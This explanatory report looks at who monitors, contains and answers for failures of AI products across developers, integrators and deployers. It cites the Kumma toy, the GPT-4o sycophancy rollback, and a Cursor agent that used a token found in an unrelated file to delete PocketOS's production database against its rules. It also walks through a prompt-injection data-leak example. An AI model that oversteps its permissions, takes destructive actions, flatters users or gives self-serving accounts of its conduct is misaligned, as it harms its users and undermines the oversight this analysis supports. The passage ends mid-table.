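Adult researchers asked the questions, and in the most explicit conversation they kept returning to the subject. Murray and colleagues thought a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. But a child would not need to ask for most of what the bear said, because it kept adding material of its own.

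The text of the GPT-4o conversations passed through OpenAI's systems, but the conversations were harmful because the bear was a children's toy. A classifier that judged each answer separately might have treated the user as an adult asking about adult matters. The start of the conversation gave a better clue to the context, and FoloToy's system prompt might have too, if it told the model that it was a teddy bear. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors its services for violations and gives companies tools to detect harmful content. Whether or not that monitoring had flagged Kumma, OpenAI had not cut the toy off before PIRG published.

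Kumma's owners could choose a different model through a web page, and the bear was running on a model from the French company Mistral when it gave one of its most widely quoted answers, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. OpenAI could not see that conversation. Only FoloToy was in a position to monitor the bear's conversations across both models. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that FoloToy told PIRG it used its own moderation system instead of OpenAI's filters. PIRG's researchers got past whatever moderation that system provided by using ordinary conversation.

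OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, as OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) reported. FoloToy's chief executive told CNN that it had withdrawn Kumma and its other AI toys and was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025).

The toys were back on sale before the end of November, after what FoloToy called a full week of review and testing. It is unclear which model the bear used after that. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore found OpenAI's new GPT-5.1 models among the choices on Kumma's web page and inferred that the suspension was over, but neither company confirmed it. Days later, The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) cited FoloToy's website as saying that the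 bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

In 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, but OpenAI told PIRG that it had not lifted its ban on the company. PIRG thought FoloToy's claim might be false. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggested that FoloToy might have opened a new account under another name or switched to one of OpenAI's open-weight models. OpenAI's classifiers would still be running on the bear's conversations if FoloToy had opened a new account, but only FoloToy or its host could check them if it had switched to an open-weight model.

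Parents can't find out who is monitoring the bear's conversations. PIRG and the children's advocacy group Fairplay led a letter, signed by 67 organisations and 42 individuals, asking toymakers to be more open. Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies* lists what buyers are not told, including which models the toys use, how the companies tested them and what guardrails they added. If parents knew which model a toy used, they would at least know which developer to complain to.

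### Asking customers what they are building

If FoloToy had told OpenAI at the start that Kumma was for children, OpenAI would have had less to infer from the product's conversations. For its March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys.*, PIRG tested whether AI companies ask developers if their products are for children by applying for developer access to models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic. It signed up openly as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", according to Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*.

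Landymore reported that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked PIRG no substantive questions, only for basic details such as an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked how PIRG intended to use its models and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then used three of the five platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes.

The companies' rules for their own chatbots are stricter than this process suggests. OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13, and Anthropic bars everyone under 18. Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use Gemini. Google may have known about one such customer, since Murray and colleagues had already found a Google case study that seemed to imply Gemini helped provide the guardrails in robots from Miko, which sells to children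 as young as five.

OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer using its API, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help ensure nobody uses its services to harm minors. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the report, told Landymore that the companies were "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties".

PIRG tested only the sign-up process and did not put a toy on sale, so its test can't show whether OpenAI's classifiers would have caught a bad toy later. Anthropic's questions would not stop a dishonest toymaker, who could lie on the form. Model developers also have a commercial reason to keep sign-up short, since a programmer who has to wait a week for approval may go to a competitor.

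Still, OpenAI's reply overlooks that a classifier works better when it has information about the product it is monitoring. An explanation of sexual role-play might be acceptable in an adult's chatbot, but if the account holder has declared a children's toy, a single such answer is enough to justify an alert. An honest toymaker can answer the question in a minute, and the developer gets a list of everyone who has said they are making a product for children, which Cross said she would want if she were the developer. A false answer would also be useful, because the developer could ban the customer for lying without arguing about what the toy said.

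An integrator should have to keep its declaration current. If it declares a product as a general-purpose assistant and sells it to a school a year later, it should have to update the declaration, just as a carmaker has to recheck a chip's assumptions of use when it changes the car.

### Resold access and downloaded models

Vetting and account bans rely on the assumption that the account holder is the company using the model, or at least knows who is. Resellers break this assumption. Some are ordinary businesses, like the one through which Steel and colleagues accessed the models in their audit. Others may obtain access and resell it against the developer's rules.

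When several buyers share a reseller's account, the developer sees one account with unusually varied traffic. If the developer bans it, the buyers can move to another account, and the developer has learned little about who they are. A classifier that looks for patterns can mix the buyers' requests together. It can also miss an attack that one buyer has spread over several resellers.

The developer of a downloaded model has no account to ban and no traffic to check. A responsible integrator can run its own classifiers on the same server, but an attacker will leave them out. Monitoring of open-weight models therefore has to come from whoever deploys them and, in the case of attacks, from the organisations under attack.

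### Sharing alerts without sharing conversations

Monitoring requires somebody to read or listen to conversations that users may regard as private, such as clinic transcripts that contain diagnoses or a toy's recordings of a child's voice. Murray and colleagues warn that criminals are more likely to obtain children's data when it is collected in large amounts, kept for a long time and shared widely. An obligation to log every conversation with Kumma would have helped an investigator, but it would also have created a collection of children's recordings that was valuable to criminals.

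Zero data retention stops the collection of user data, but it also removes the record of earlier interactions. OpenAI points out that some threats become visible only across several interactions. Someone may probe a model's safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts or disguise an attack as routine research. An AI agent may also keep working after the user has told it to stop, and each step looks like ordinary work when examined alone.

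OpenAI's proposed solution is Private Safety Processing. The customer's text stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it in its own records, and can share the relevant text with OpenAI to appeal or explain. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026 and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

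Anthropic's customers may get something similar. Those eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme can use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock with zero retention until the end of 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days, like everyone else's, but the plan is to let them hold the encryption keys and choose their own storage.

These designs work well with an honest integrator, which gets both the alert and the text needed to understand it. They work less well when the integrator is at fault. Under OpenAI's design, FoloToy would have received the full alert about its own bear, while OpenAI would have received only a category and a severity rating. That might have been enough to suspend FoloToy, but OpenAI could not have read the conversation to check whether the classifier was right, and FoloToy would have had little reason to send it. Provider and customer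 could agree in advance that, above a certain severity, the customer must either release the text or show it to an independent reviewer.

Neither design sends alerts to the deployer. A clinic doesn't hold the account, so it will learn of a warning about its assistant only if the integrator passes it on. The clinic's contract should require the integrator to do so. The alert could give the time, the model version, the type of problem and the number of notes affected, without any patient's words. This is more useful to the clinic than a right to read the integrator's raw logs, which it probably doesn't have the staff or time to review. The clinic should not have to pay extra for alerts, the way Microsoft's customers had to for the log that exposed the stolen key.

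Clinics also need a way to report harm to the integrator. The integrator could give every note a reference number and use it to store the model version, the system prompt version and any change the doctor made to a drug or dose. The clinic would keep the transcript. If a patient came to harm, the clinic could send the integrator the number and a short description, and the integrator could search for similar corrections at other clinics without reading any transcripts. The integrator's record would contain far less about each patient than a transcript does, so the integrator could justify keeping it for years instead of 30 days.

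The integrator should be accountable for reviewing the corrections because only it has the records from every clinic. The companies should agree on a threshold, such as three corrections of the same kind in a week across all clinics, above which the integrator must investigate and tell the clinics. The clinics should also compare a random sample of notes with the recordings, because a doctor who approves notes without reading them leaves no corrections to count.

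## Responding when something goes wrong

Suppose doctors at three clinics correct "once a day" to "once a week" in the assistant's methotrexate notes within a few days. That crosses the threshold the integrator agreed with the clinics, so the integrator has to investigate. Meanwhile, the assistant is still writing notes, and some patients may already be taking the drug every day.

### Who can do what

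A full response has six steps, and the company with the information for a step often lacks the power to act on it:

| Step | Who has the information | Who has the power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | The clinic sees the harm; the integrator sees corrections from every clinic | Either can raise the alarm |
| Find the cause | The integrator knows the prompt and settings; the developer knows what changed in the model | The integrator can test the product; only the developer can investigate the original training |
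| Contain the problem | The clinic knows which doctors rely on the assistant | The clinic can stop using it; the integrator can switch it off everywhere; the developer or host can withdraw a model version |
| Repair the product | Whoever found the cause | The company whose part is at fault; sometimes the integrator, with a workaround |
| Notify people | The developer or host knows the integrators; the integrator knows the clinics; the clinic knows the patients | Each can reach only its own customers or patients |
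| Learn from it | Every company has part of the record | Each can change only its own tests and designs |

Containment should usually begin before anyone knows the cause. A clinic can go back to writing its own notes within the hour, and the integrator can switch off the medication section for every clinic while it investigates.

To find the cause, the integrator can rerun the same transcript through the product, changing one thing at a time. If restoring last month's system prompt removes the error, the new prompt is probably the cause. If the model makes the same mistake without the integrator's prompt and template, the integrator should send the case to the developer. These tests only work if the integrator runs each version several times and the developer still offers the model version that wrote the note.

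Fixing the assistant does not correct the notes it has already written. Only the clinic can search its records for those notes and phone the patients. If the developer finds the fault first, its warning has to pass through the integrator and then the clinic, and one slow company delays everyone after it. Laws set deadlines for some reports to regulators, but a patient on a daily dose of methotrexate may need a call the same day.

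### Tools for containing a failure

An integrator can change its system prompt in minutes, and the change applies to every new request. For example, the integrator might tell the assistant to leave the dosing interval blank unless the doctor states it twice. But the model may not always follow the new instruction, and the new prompt may cause other mistakes.

Rolling back to an earlier version is more thorough because it also removes faults nobody has understood yet. The developer can do this for everyone, and the integrator can do it for its own product if the old version is still available. However, a rollback brings back any faults the newer version fixed, and it can't undo what an agent has already done in other systems.

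An agent that can edit prescriptions or delete files needs a digital key, such as a password or token, that another system accepts. The company that runs that system and the customer the key belongs to can each revoke it. This stops an agent that is still causing damage, provided that someone notices in time and knows which key it is using. Any other software that relies on the same key will also stop working.

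A provider can also suspend a customer, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma bear. Suspension works even if the customer refuses to cooperate, but it can cut off many people who did nothing wrong. A note later added to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that on 20 May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the account of Railway, which hosts other firms' software, and took the company offline. Railway's customers depended on that account, but they did not hold it and could not appeal the block.

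A physical product may need a recall, since taking a toy off the shelves doesn't remove the ones children already have. If the toy sends each conversation to the maker's server, the maker can switch off the chatbot remotely, but the maker has to recall or update a toy that runs its model on its own chip.

A developer can't recall model weights once others have downloaded them, because it can't reach the copies and usually doesn't know who has them. A carmaker, by contrast, can trace owners through vehicle registrations. Even if the licence lets the developer order users to stop using the model, it would first have to find them. The developer can take the file down, publish a corrected model and ask people to switch, but by then others may have fine-tuned or compressed the faulty model and published the result under a new name.

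A cloud host that offers an open-weight model can replace its copy, which protects the host's customers. An integrator that runs its own copy has to watch for the developer's announcements and replace the copy itself. In return, no other company can change or withdraw that copy without warning.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

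The update had done well in OpenAI's tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal that kept flattery in check.

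OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the model's behavior was clearly a problem. Late that night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), explained that prompting alone would not be enough because once training has made a model flattering, the behavior is in its weights.

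OpenAI could see how people used ChatGPT, write the model's instructions and restore the old model without asking another company. Even so, some users had the flattering version for about five days. A chain of separate companies would probably take longer to fix a similar problem.

It is unclear whether the update also reached products that other companies had built on OpenAI's API. The Decoder reported at the time that the API option "chatgpt-4o-latest" pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, so integrators using it should have received the flattering version too. Integrators that had chosen a fixed version of the model should have been unaffected. But OpenAI's account of the incident covers only ChatGPT, and does not confirm that API customers were affected or give a date when their model returned to normal.

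If the update did reach the API, Sunday night's repair probably didn't, because it changed ChatGPT's instructions. An integrator would have had to write its own correction or wait for the rollback, and it might not have known that it needed to do either. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT and to explain the known limitations of each. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was offering developers the GPT-4.1 series as a steadier alternative, which helps an integrator choose a model for its next product but doesn't explain why an existing product's behavior has changed.

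### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data those companies relied on. The agent was part of Cursor, a programming tool, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept the database on Railway, which supplied no part of the agent.

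The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment meant to be separate from the live product, when it encountered mismatched login details. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses.

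The agent sent Railway a single command to delete a volume, which turned out to hold the production data. Railway's API deleted it immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume's backups seemed to disappear too, and Crane cited Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He said it took nine seconds.

The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

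#### How the data came back

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. Cooper replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

Railway restored it on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that both men said this took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Crane praised Cooper for stepping in "the moment he found out", which is hard to reconcile with the reply Crane had quoted from Friday. PocketOS's customers waited about two days for the repair, and a named contact with the authority to start a recovery might have saved them most of that time.

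The backups still existed. Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the deletion carried over to the backups and made them look unavailable in the interface. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who have not asked for backups. He does not specify which copy Railway used to restore the data. Tom's Hardware reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) that the data was restored "apparently in full".

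Railway therefore had a way to rescue PocketOS that PocketOS didn't know about. A customer can't plan around a backup it doesn't know exists, so it also needs one its provider can't delete. The $124 billion Australian fund in The Pragmatic Engineer's headline would have lost everything it stored with Google Cloud in 2024 if it had not kept a backup elsewhere.

#### What the agent's confession is worth

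Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken every rule it was given. Newspapers and websites repeated this as a confession.

The agent's own account is weak evidence of the cause. A language model asked to explain a disaster will produce a plausible explanation, whether or not it matches the process that led to the command. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can tell users what they seem to want to hear. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, written after an interview with Crane, advises demanding the session log, the record of what the agent read and did at each step. ServiceNow sells software for controlling AI agents, but its advice on this point is sound.

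Other evidence supports this account of the main events. Railway confirmed the command, the token and the immediate deletion, and ServiceNow's interviewer saw that the project rules did forbid destructive commands the user had not requested. The agent's reason for choosing deletion is much less certain. Crane doesn't mention whether PocketOS had set Cursor to run commands without asking for approval, which matters a great deal when dividing the blame between PocketOS and Cursor.

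#### Four companies with a part in it

| Company | What it controlled | What it said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Where it kept its tokens, the project rules, and any backups outside Railway | Blamed Cursor and Railway; later accepted that keeping a production key on a computer was its own mistake | Crane showed ServiceNow his new setup, but its article does not describe it |
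| Cursor | The agent's standing instructions, its tools, and the approval settings on offer | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement | Version 3.6 offers automatic review of commands |
| Anthropic | The model's training, and so its tendency to take such shortcuts | Tom's Hardware had seen no statement | Tom's Hardware reported no change |
| Railway | What each token could do, how deletion worked, and its own backups | Called the agent a "rogue customer AI" but accepted that its API lacked a safeguard | Customers can undo deletions through the API for 48 hours |

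Crane's admission appears in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026), where he also argues that he paid for safeguards that failed, and compares his suppliers to a carmaker that sold him nonexistent airbags. His complaint about Railway's deletions holds up well, because anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their mind, but the API offered no such delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that the API now has the same delay, and Railway now also delays the deletion of backups.

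He was only partly right about tokens. He wrote that Railway's customers could not limit a token to one environment, so every token had full access. Abdelwahab replied that customers could create tokens limited to a single project or environment, and that PocketOS's token was the broadest kind. But Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's process for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest path produced one with too much access. As with Capital One's firewall, customers had to know to choose the safer option.

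Crane also wanted tokens that could do only one kind of job. Railway's *Public API* still describes its account, workspace and project tokens by the resources they can reach, and lists no way to let one of them change web addresses but not delete storage. Apps that ask a user for permission can receive more specific rights, but an agent that finds a production token in a file might still do damage. PocketOS would now have two days to restore a deleted volume.

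Cursor's safeguards are harder to judge because the company has not published its own account. Crane quotes a promise in Cursor's documentation that guardrails can stop commands from destroying production systems. But in *Critical incident*, a Cursor forum thread about an agent that deleted a user's documents, support staff explained that Cursor's protection for outside files covers only the editing tools, not terminal commands. A terminal command deleted PocketOS's data. If a user has turned on Auto-Run, the agent runs even destructive commands without asking.

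In Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, introduced in version 3.6, a second AI reviews commands that are neither pre-approved nor suitable for an isolated sandbox. It can allow the command, suggest another approach or ask the user. Cursor says the mode allows longer runs, fewer approval prompts and safer execution, and does not mention PocketOS. A forum announcement of the feature warns that the reviewer makes mistakes and is "not a security boundary".

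#### Would a confirmation have helped?

Crane called for destructive commands to require a confirmation that the agent can't complete itself, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. This might have saved his data, but people get used to approving prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, and Anthropic was arguing for a mode with fewer prompts, but the figure suggests that many users approve by reflex. A rare request by text message would get more attention than a frequent permission prompt.

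An undo period works even if nobody is watching when the mistake happens. PocketOS noticed its loss within minutes, so a 48-hour undo period would have reduced a lost weekend to a short interruption. It would also inconvenience Railway's other customers very little, since few people need a volume deleted immediately.

The new delay covers only one way of destroying data. After the PocketOS recovery, a business running children's science classes lost its records to a command inside its database that deleted the tables but left the volume intact. Its owner, posting on Railway's forum as docrocket-mad in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same rescue, citing Abdelwahab's article, which the owner thought had given the impression of broader protection. The owner learned from a reply that the safeguards that saved PocketOS apply when someone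 deletes a volume. Railway could not reverse a command within the database unless the customer had made backups, so an agent with the database password could do the same damage today.

PocketOS, Cursor and Railway each had a chance to stop the deletion or limit its effects. PocketOS could have stored the token where the agent couldn't read it, Cursor could have required approval, and Railway could have delayed the deletion. ServiceNow describes the tools as working on the assumption that someone else would catch a mistake. Anthropic had less control over this incident, but it is the only one of the four companies that could make the model less inclined to use a token it comes across. Crane left the question of the model's responsibility for a later article.

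### Warning other products

Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib, so other companies had a good chance of hearing about the danger. A wrong dosing interval at three clinics would not attract that much attention, even if a dozen other medical products used the same model.

The integrator that finds the fault would have to warn the developer before the developer could warn others down the chain. The integrator should send a short example without any patient's details, along with the model version, the instructions and settings, the number of attempts, and how many produced the error. The developer then checks whether the model makes the same mistake without the integrator's prompt, and which other versions are affected.

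If the fault is in the model, the developer should warn every customer that uses the affected versions, because it has their contact details and the integrator does not. A cloud host has to warn customers who buy the model through its service. For downloaded weights, the developer can only publish a notice. Each integrator then tests its own product, because a fault that is dangerous in a medical note may be harmless in a recipe app.

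One incident can call for several warnings. Railway could fix its API for all its customers at once, but other hosting companies may have similar commands that delete data immediately. Cursor's users needed to know which commands its protections do not cover. The makers of other coding tools needed to know that Claude Opus 4.6 had used a key from an unrelated file. Only Anthropic and the hosts that sell its models could identify all of those makers.

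How soon a developer should tell customers about a fault depends on whether attackers could exploit it. If the developer tells thousands of customers about a new jailbreak, some attackers will soon hear of it too, so the developer has reason to prepare a fix first. Attackers gain little from learning that a model confuses daily and weekly drug doses, so the developer should warn people about that immediately, even before it understands the cause.

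*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI systems that borrows from software security. Researchers would follow rules of conduct when looking for flaws and report them on a standard form, so that developers can reproduce and rank them. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, since a flaw in one company's model may also be present in another's.

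A software bug usually either exists in a given version or doesn't, but a model may make a mistake in three attempts out of fifty. A developer that fails to reproduce the error in ten tries could close the report in good faith. Reports should therefore give the error rate, and developers should run enough attempts to detect it. The shared infrastructure is harder to set up than the report form because somebody has to know which products use which models, and integrators often keep that secret.

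Some shared channels operate in 2026, but they do only part of this job. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469 and notes that Railway helped recover the data. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor. Its AI-generated summary, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), describes significant data loss but omits the recovery. These registers help researchers find patterns across incidents, but neither has a list of the products that run on Claude Opus 4.6, so neither can directly warn the makers of those products.

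Large developers also have a private channel through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. PocketOS and the clinic's integrator are not members, so they would learn of a flaw this way only if their supplier chose to tell them.

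## What AI contracts and responsibility tables assign

An integrator can insist on a retest, a rollback or a warning from its supplier only if the contract provides for one. Most integrators buy a model on the developer's standard terms, which leave nearly all the checking to the customer. Industry groups have published responsibility tables that assign more of this work to developers, but the tables are not binding until a company writes them into a contract.

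### The terms on which developers sell

Suppose the integrator behind the note-taking assistant buys access to Claude. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the integrator responsible for evaluating whether the model's outputs suit its purpose and deciding where a person should review them. The integrator must also warn its users to check factual statements in the outputs before relying on them. Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not warrant that outputs are accurate or complete.

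OpenAI has offered slightly more. In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, it warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. This would help an integrator if a documented feature didn't work, but probably not if the model wrote "once a day" instead of "once a week". The customer was still solely responsible for evaluating the accuracy of outputs. A newer version took effect in January 2026. It still excludes indirect losses and lets customers leave after certain updates, according to clauses quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms.

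Both developers limit their liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. An integrator that spends $30,000 a year on Claude can normally recover no more than $30,000 from Anthropic, even if a wrong dose costs it far more. An integrator that launched last month may recover almost nothing. Anthropic's limit covers negligence as far as the law allows, while OpenAI's 2025 agreement made an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

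The contracts also settle who pays when an outsider sues. If a publisher sues the integrator because the model's output infringes copyright, both developers promise to cover the claim, with exceptions. Neither promises to cover a claim by an injured patient. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required the customer to cover, without a cap, claims against OpenAI related to the customer's application. If a patient had sued OpenAI over a note, the integrator might have had to pay for OpenAI's defence. Anthropic asks its customers to cover claims related to their inputs or to uses that break its rules.

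One clause in OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, does give customers a reason to use safeguards. A customer can lose its protection against copyright claims if it disabled, ignored or did not use relevant safety features that OpenAI provided. A developer could similarly accept some liability for injuries when customers turn on its safeguards and run an agreed set of tests. For medical uses, however, OpenAI's terms leave legal compliance to the customer and state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

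### Notice of changes

Anthropic gives its customers 30 days' notice of new prices, but its commercial terms don't promise similar notice of changes in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 agreement required an email if an update materially reduced what the service could do. The customer then had five business days to decide whether to leave. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would probably not have triggered this clause, because the model could still do everything it had done before.

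Developers give better notice when they retire a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, but tells customers on cloud platforms to check their own retirement dates instead of relying on an email. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Preview models may get only about two weeks, and any of these periods can be shorter if safety or compliance requires it.

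OpenAI's list of retirements does not always seem to follow this policy. In 2025, OpenAI offered developers GPT-4.1 as a steadier alternative to the changing ChatGPT model. On 14 October 2026, it announced that GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice instead of six, and the list gives no reason for the shorter period.

Fine-tuned versions shut down with the model they are based on. If the integrator had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on consultation transcripts, it would lose the fine-tuned version in January too. OpenAI is also closing its self-service fine-tuning platform to existing customers on 6 January, so the integrator would have less than three months to train a replacement there. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on the old and new models before they switch, so the notice period is also the time the integrator has for testing.

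| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates outputs | The customer | The customer |
| What the developer warrants about the service | Nothing about its quality or accuracy | That it matches its documentation (2025 agreement) |
| Limit on liability | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
| Notice of changed behaviour | None in the commercial terms | Only if an update materially reduces functionality (2025 agreement) |
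| Notice of a model's retirement | At least 60 days | Usually at least six months for generally available models |

Open-weight models come with a licence instead of a service contract. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, a short standard text that lets anyone use, change and sell the model if they keep the licence notice. The licence disclaims all warranties and liability, and it doesn't require anyone to test the model, add safeguards or announce faults. An integrator that uses R1 doesn't have to worry about a retirement date, but no supplier owes it a repair if the model is faulty.

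### When a person must check the output

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more specific about safeguards than its commercial terms. If a product uses Claude to recommend a treatment or adjust a dose for a particular person, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before it reaches the patient. The patient must also be told that AI helped produce it. Similar rules apply in areas such as credit, housing and employment. If Claude controls dangerous equipment, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and the equipment's safety limits must not depend on Claude.

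In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited these rules to outputs that consumers see and exempted dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for such recommendations.

The note-taking assistant probably still falls outside the rules, because the policy exempts internal drafting and summarising, and carrying out a decision that a person has already made. The assistant is only supposed to record doses. If the integrator added a feature that suggested them, the policy would require a qualified reviewer. But an incorrectly recorded dose can mislead a doctor who trusts the notes as easily as a bad suggestion can, so the clinic shouldn't take the exemption to mean that nobody needs to read them.

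The policy also doesn't specify which company has to arrange the review. Anthropic applies the word "users" to everyone who submits inputs, including integrators, companies that reach Claude through a cloud host, and the people who use the finished products. The integrator may assume that the clinic will provide the reviewer, while the clinic may never have seen the policy, so the contract between them has to assign this responsibility.

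Anthropic monitors for violations and can suspend a customer that breaks the policy. Its commercial terms also allow it to suspend access because of an attack on its service, or because serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It accepts no liability for the consequences. The clinic could therefore lose access even if neither it nor the integrator has done anything wrong, so it needs to be able to write its own notes at short notice.

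### Five layers and one leaking chatbot

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that develops guidance on AI security. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) extends the cloud providers' division of duties to a longer chain of companies. It divides an AI system into five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider. Its central principle is that each activity should have exactly one accountable party, although other companies may do the work or support it.

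CoSAI illustrates the layers with a customer service chatbot that is connected to a database. An attacker uses prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads, to get past the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot then reveals customers' personal data. In the terms used here for the companies, CoSAI divides accountability as follows:

| Layer | Accountable party | What it answers for |
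|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model developer | How susceptible the model is to prompt injection, and documenting its known weaknesses |
| Platform | The cloud or platform provider | Keeping customers' systems separate, so that the damage doesn't spread |
| Application | The integrator | Safeguards, checks on incoming text, and limits on the data the chatbot can reach |
| Information, and business and usage | The deployer | Classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having incident procedures |

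CoSAI wants the four companies to ask which layer's controls failed and who must fix each one, which is better than blaming each other. The integrator's row is especially useful because it makes one company responsible for a common mistake, giving a program access to more data than it needs, as happened with Capital One's firewall.

But the data could still leak even if all four companies did what the table requires. The developer may have documented the weakness, the platform may have isolated its customers from one another, and the deployer may have had a good reason to let the chatbot read customer records. The integrator's safeguards may have stopped every attack it knew about but missed a new one. No company would then have obviously failed, so the table doesn't settle who should pay for better protection.

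The example also doesn't name a company to detect the leak or coordinate the response. The question of who owns detection and containment appears only in an appendix, as a sample prompt that readers can give to an AI system along with the framework. A company that uses the prompt will get a plausible division of labour that its suppliers haven't agreed to.

Another CoSAI table assigns responsibility for each kind of text that reaches the model. If the customer builds its chatbot on a managed platform, the customer is responsible for the system prompt, while responsibility for retrieved documents is "shared". This is a bad exception to the one-party principle because attackers can hide instructions in those documents.

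### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) is much more detailed than CoSAI's tables assigning components to parties, which have 17 rows in total. The matrix contains 243 control objectives, or things a company should ensure, in 18 security domains. The alliance is an industry body that also publishes a widely used set of controls for cloud computing.

The matrix records who owns each control and distinguishes five roles. A model provider trains and distributes models, an application provider builds products on them, and an AI customer uses them. A cloud provider supplies the infrastructure, and an "orchestrated service provider" runs the platforms that connect models to a business's systems. Each role has its own guidelines for implementing and auditing the controls, so a clinic can start with those for AI customers.

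The roles are less clear for a fine-tuner. The alliance counts companies that distribute fine-tuned models as model providers, so the note-taking assistant has two providers, the original developer and the fine-tuner. If a control is assigned to the "model provider", the companies still have to decide which of the two is responsible for it.

### Four tests of the division

A clinic needs to know who retests a model after fine-tuning, who watches what happens to patients, who can stop the product, and who warns other customers. The developers' terms and CoSAI's framework answer some of these questions:

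| Duty | Developers' terms | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|
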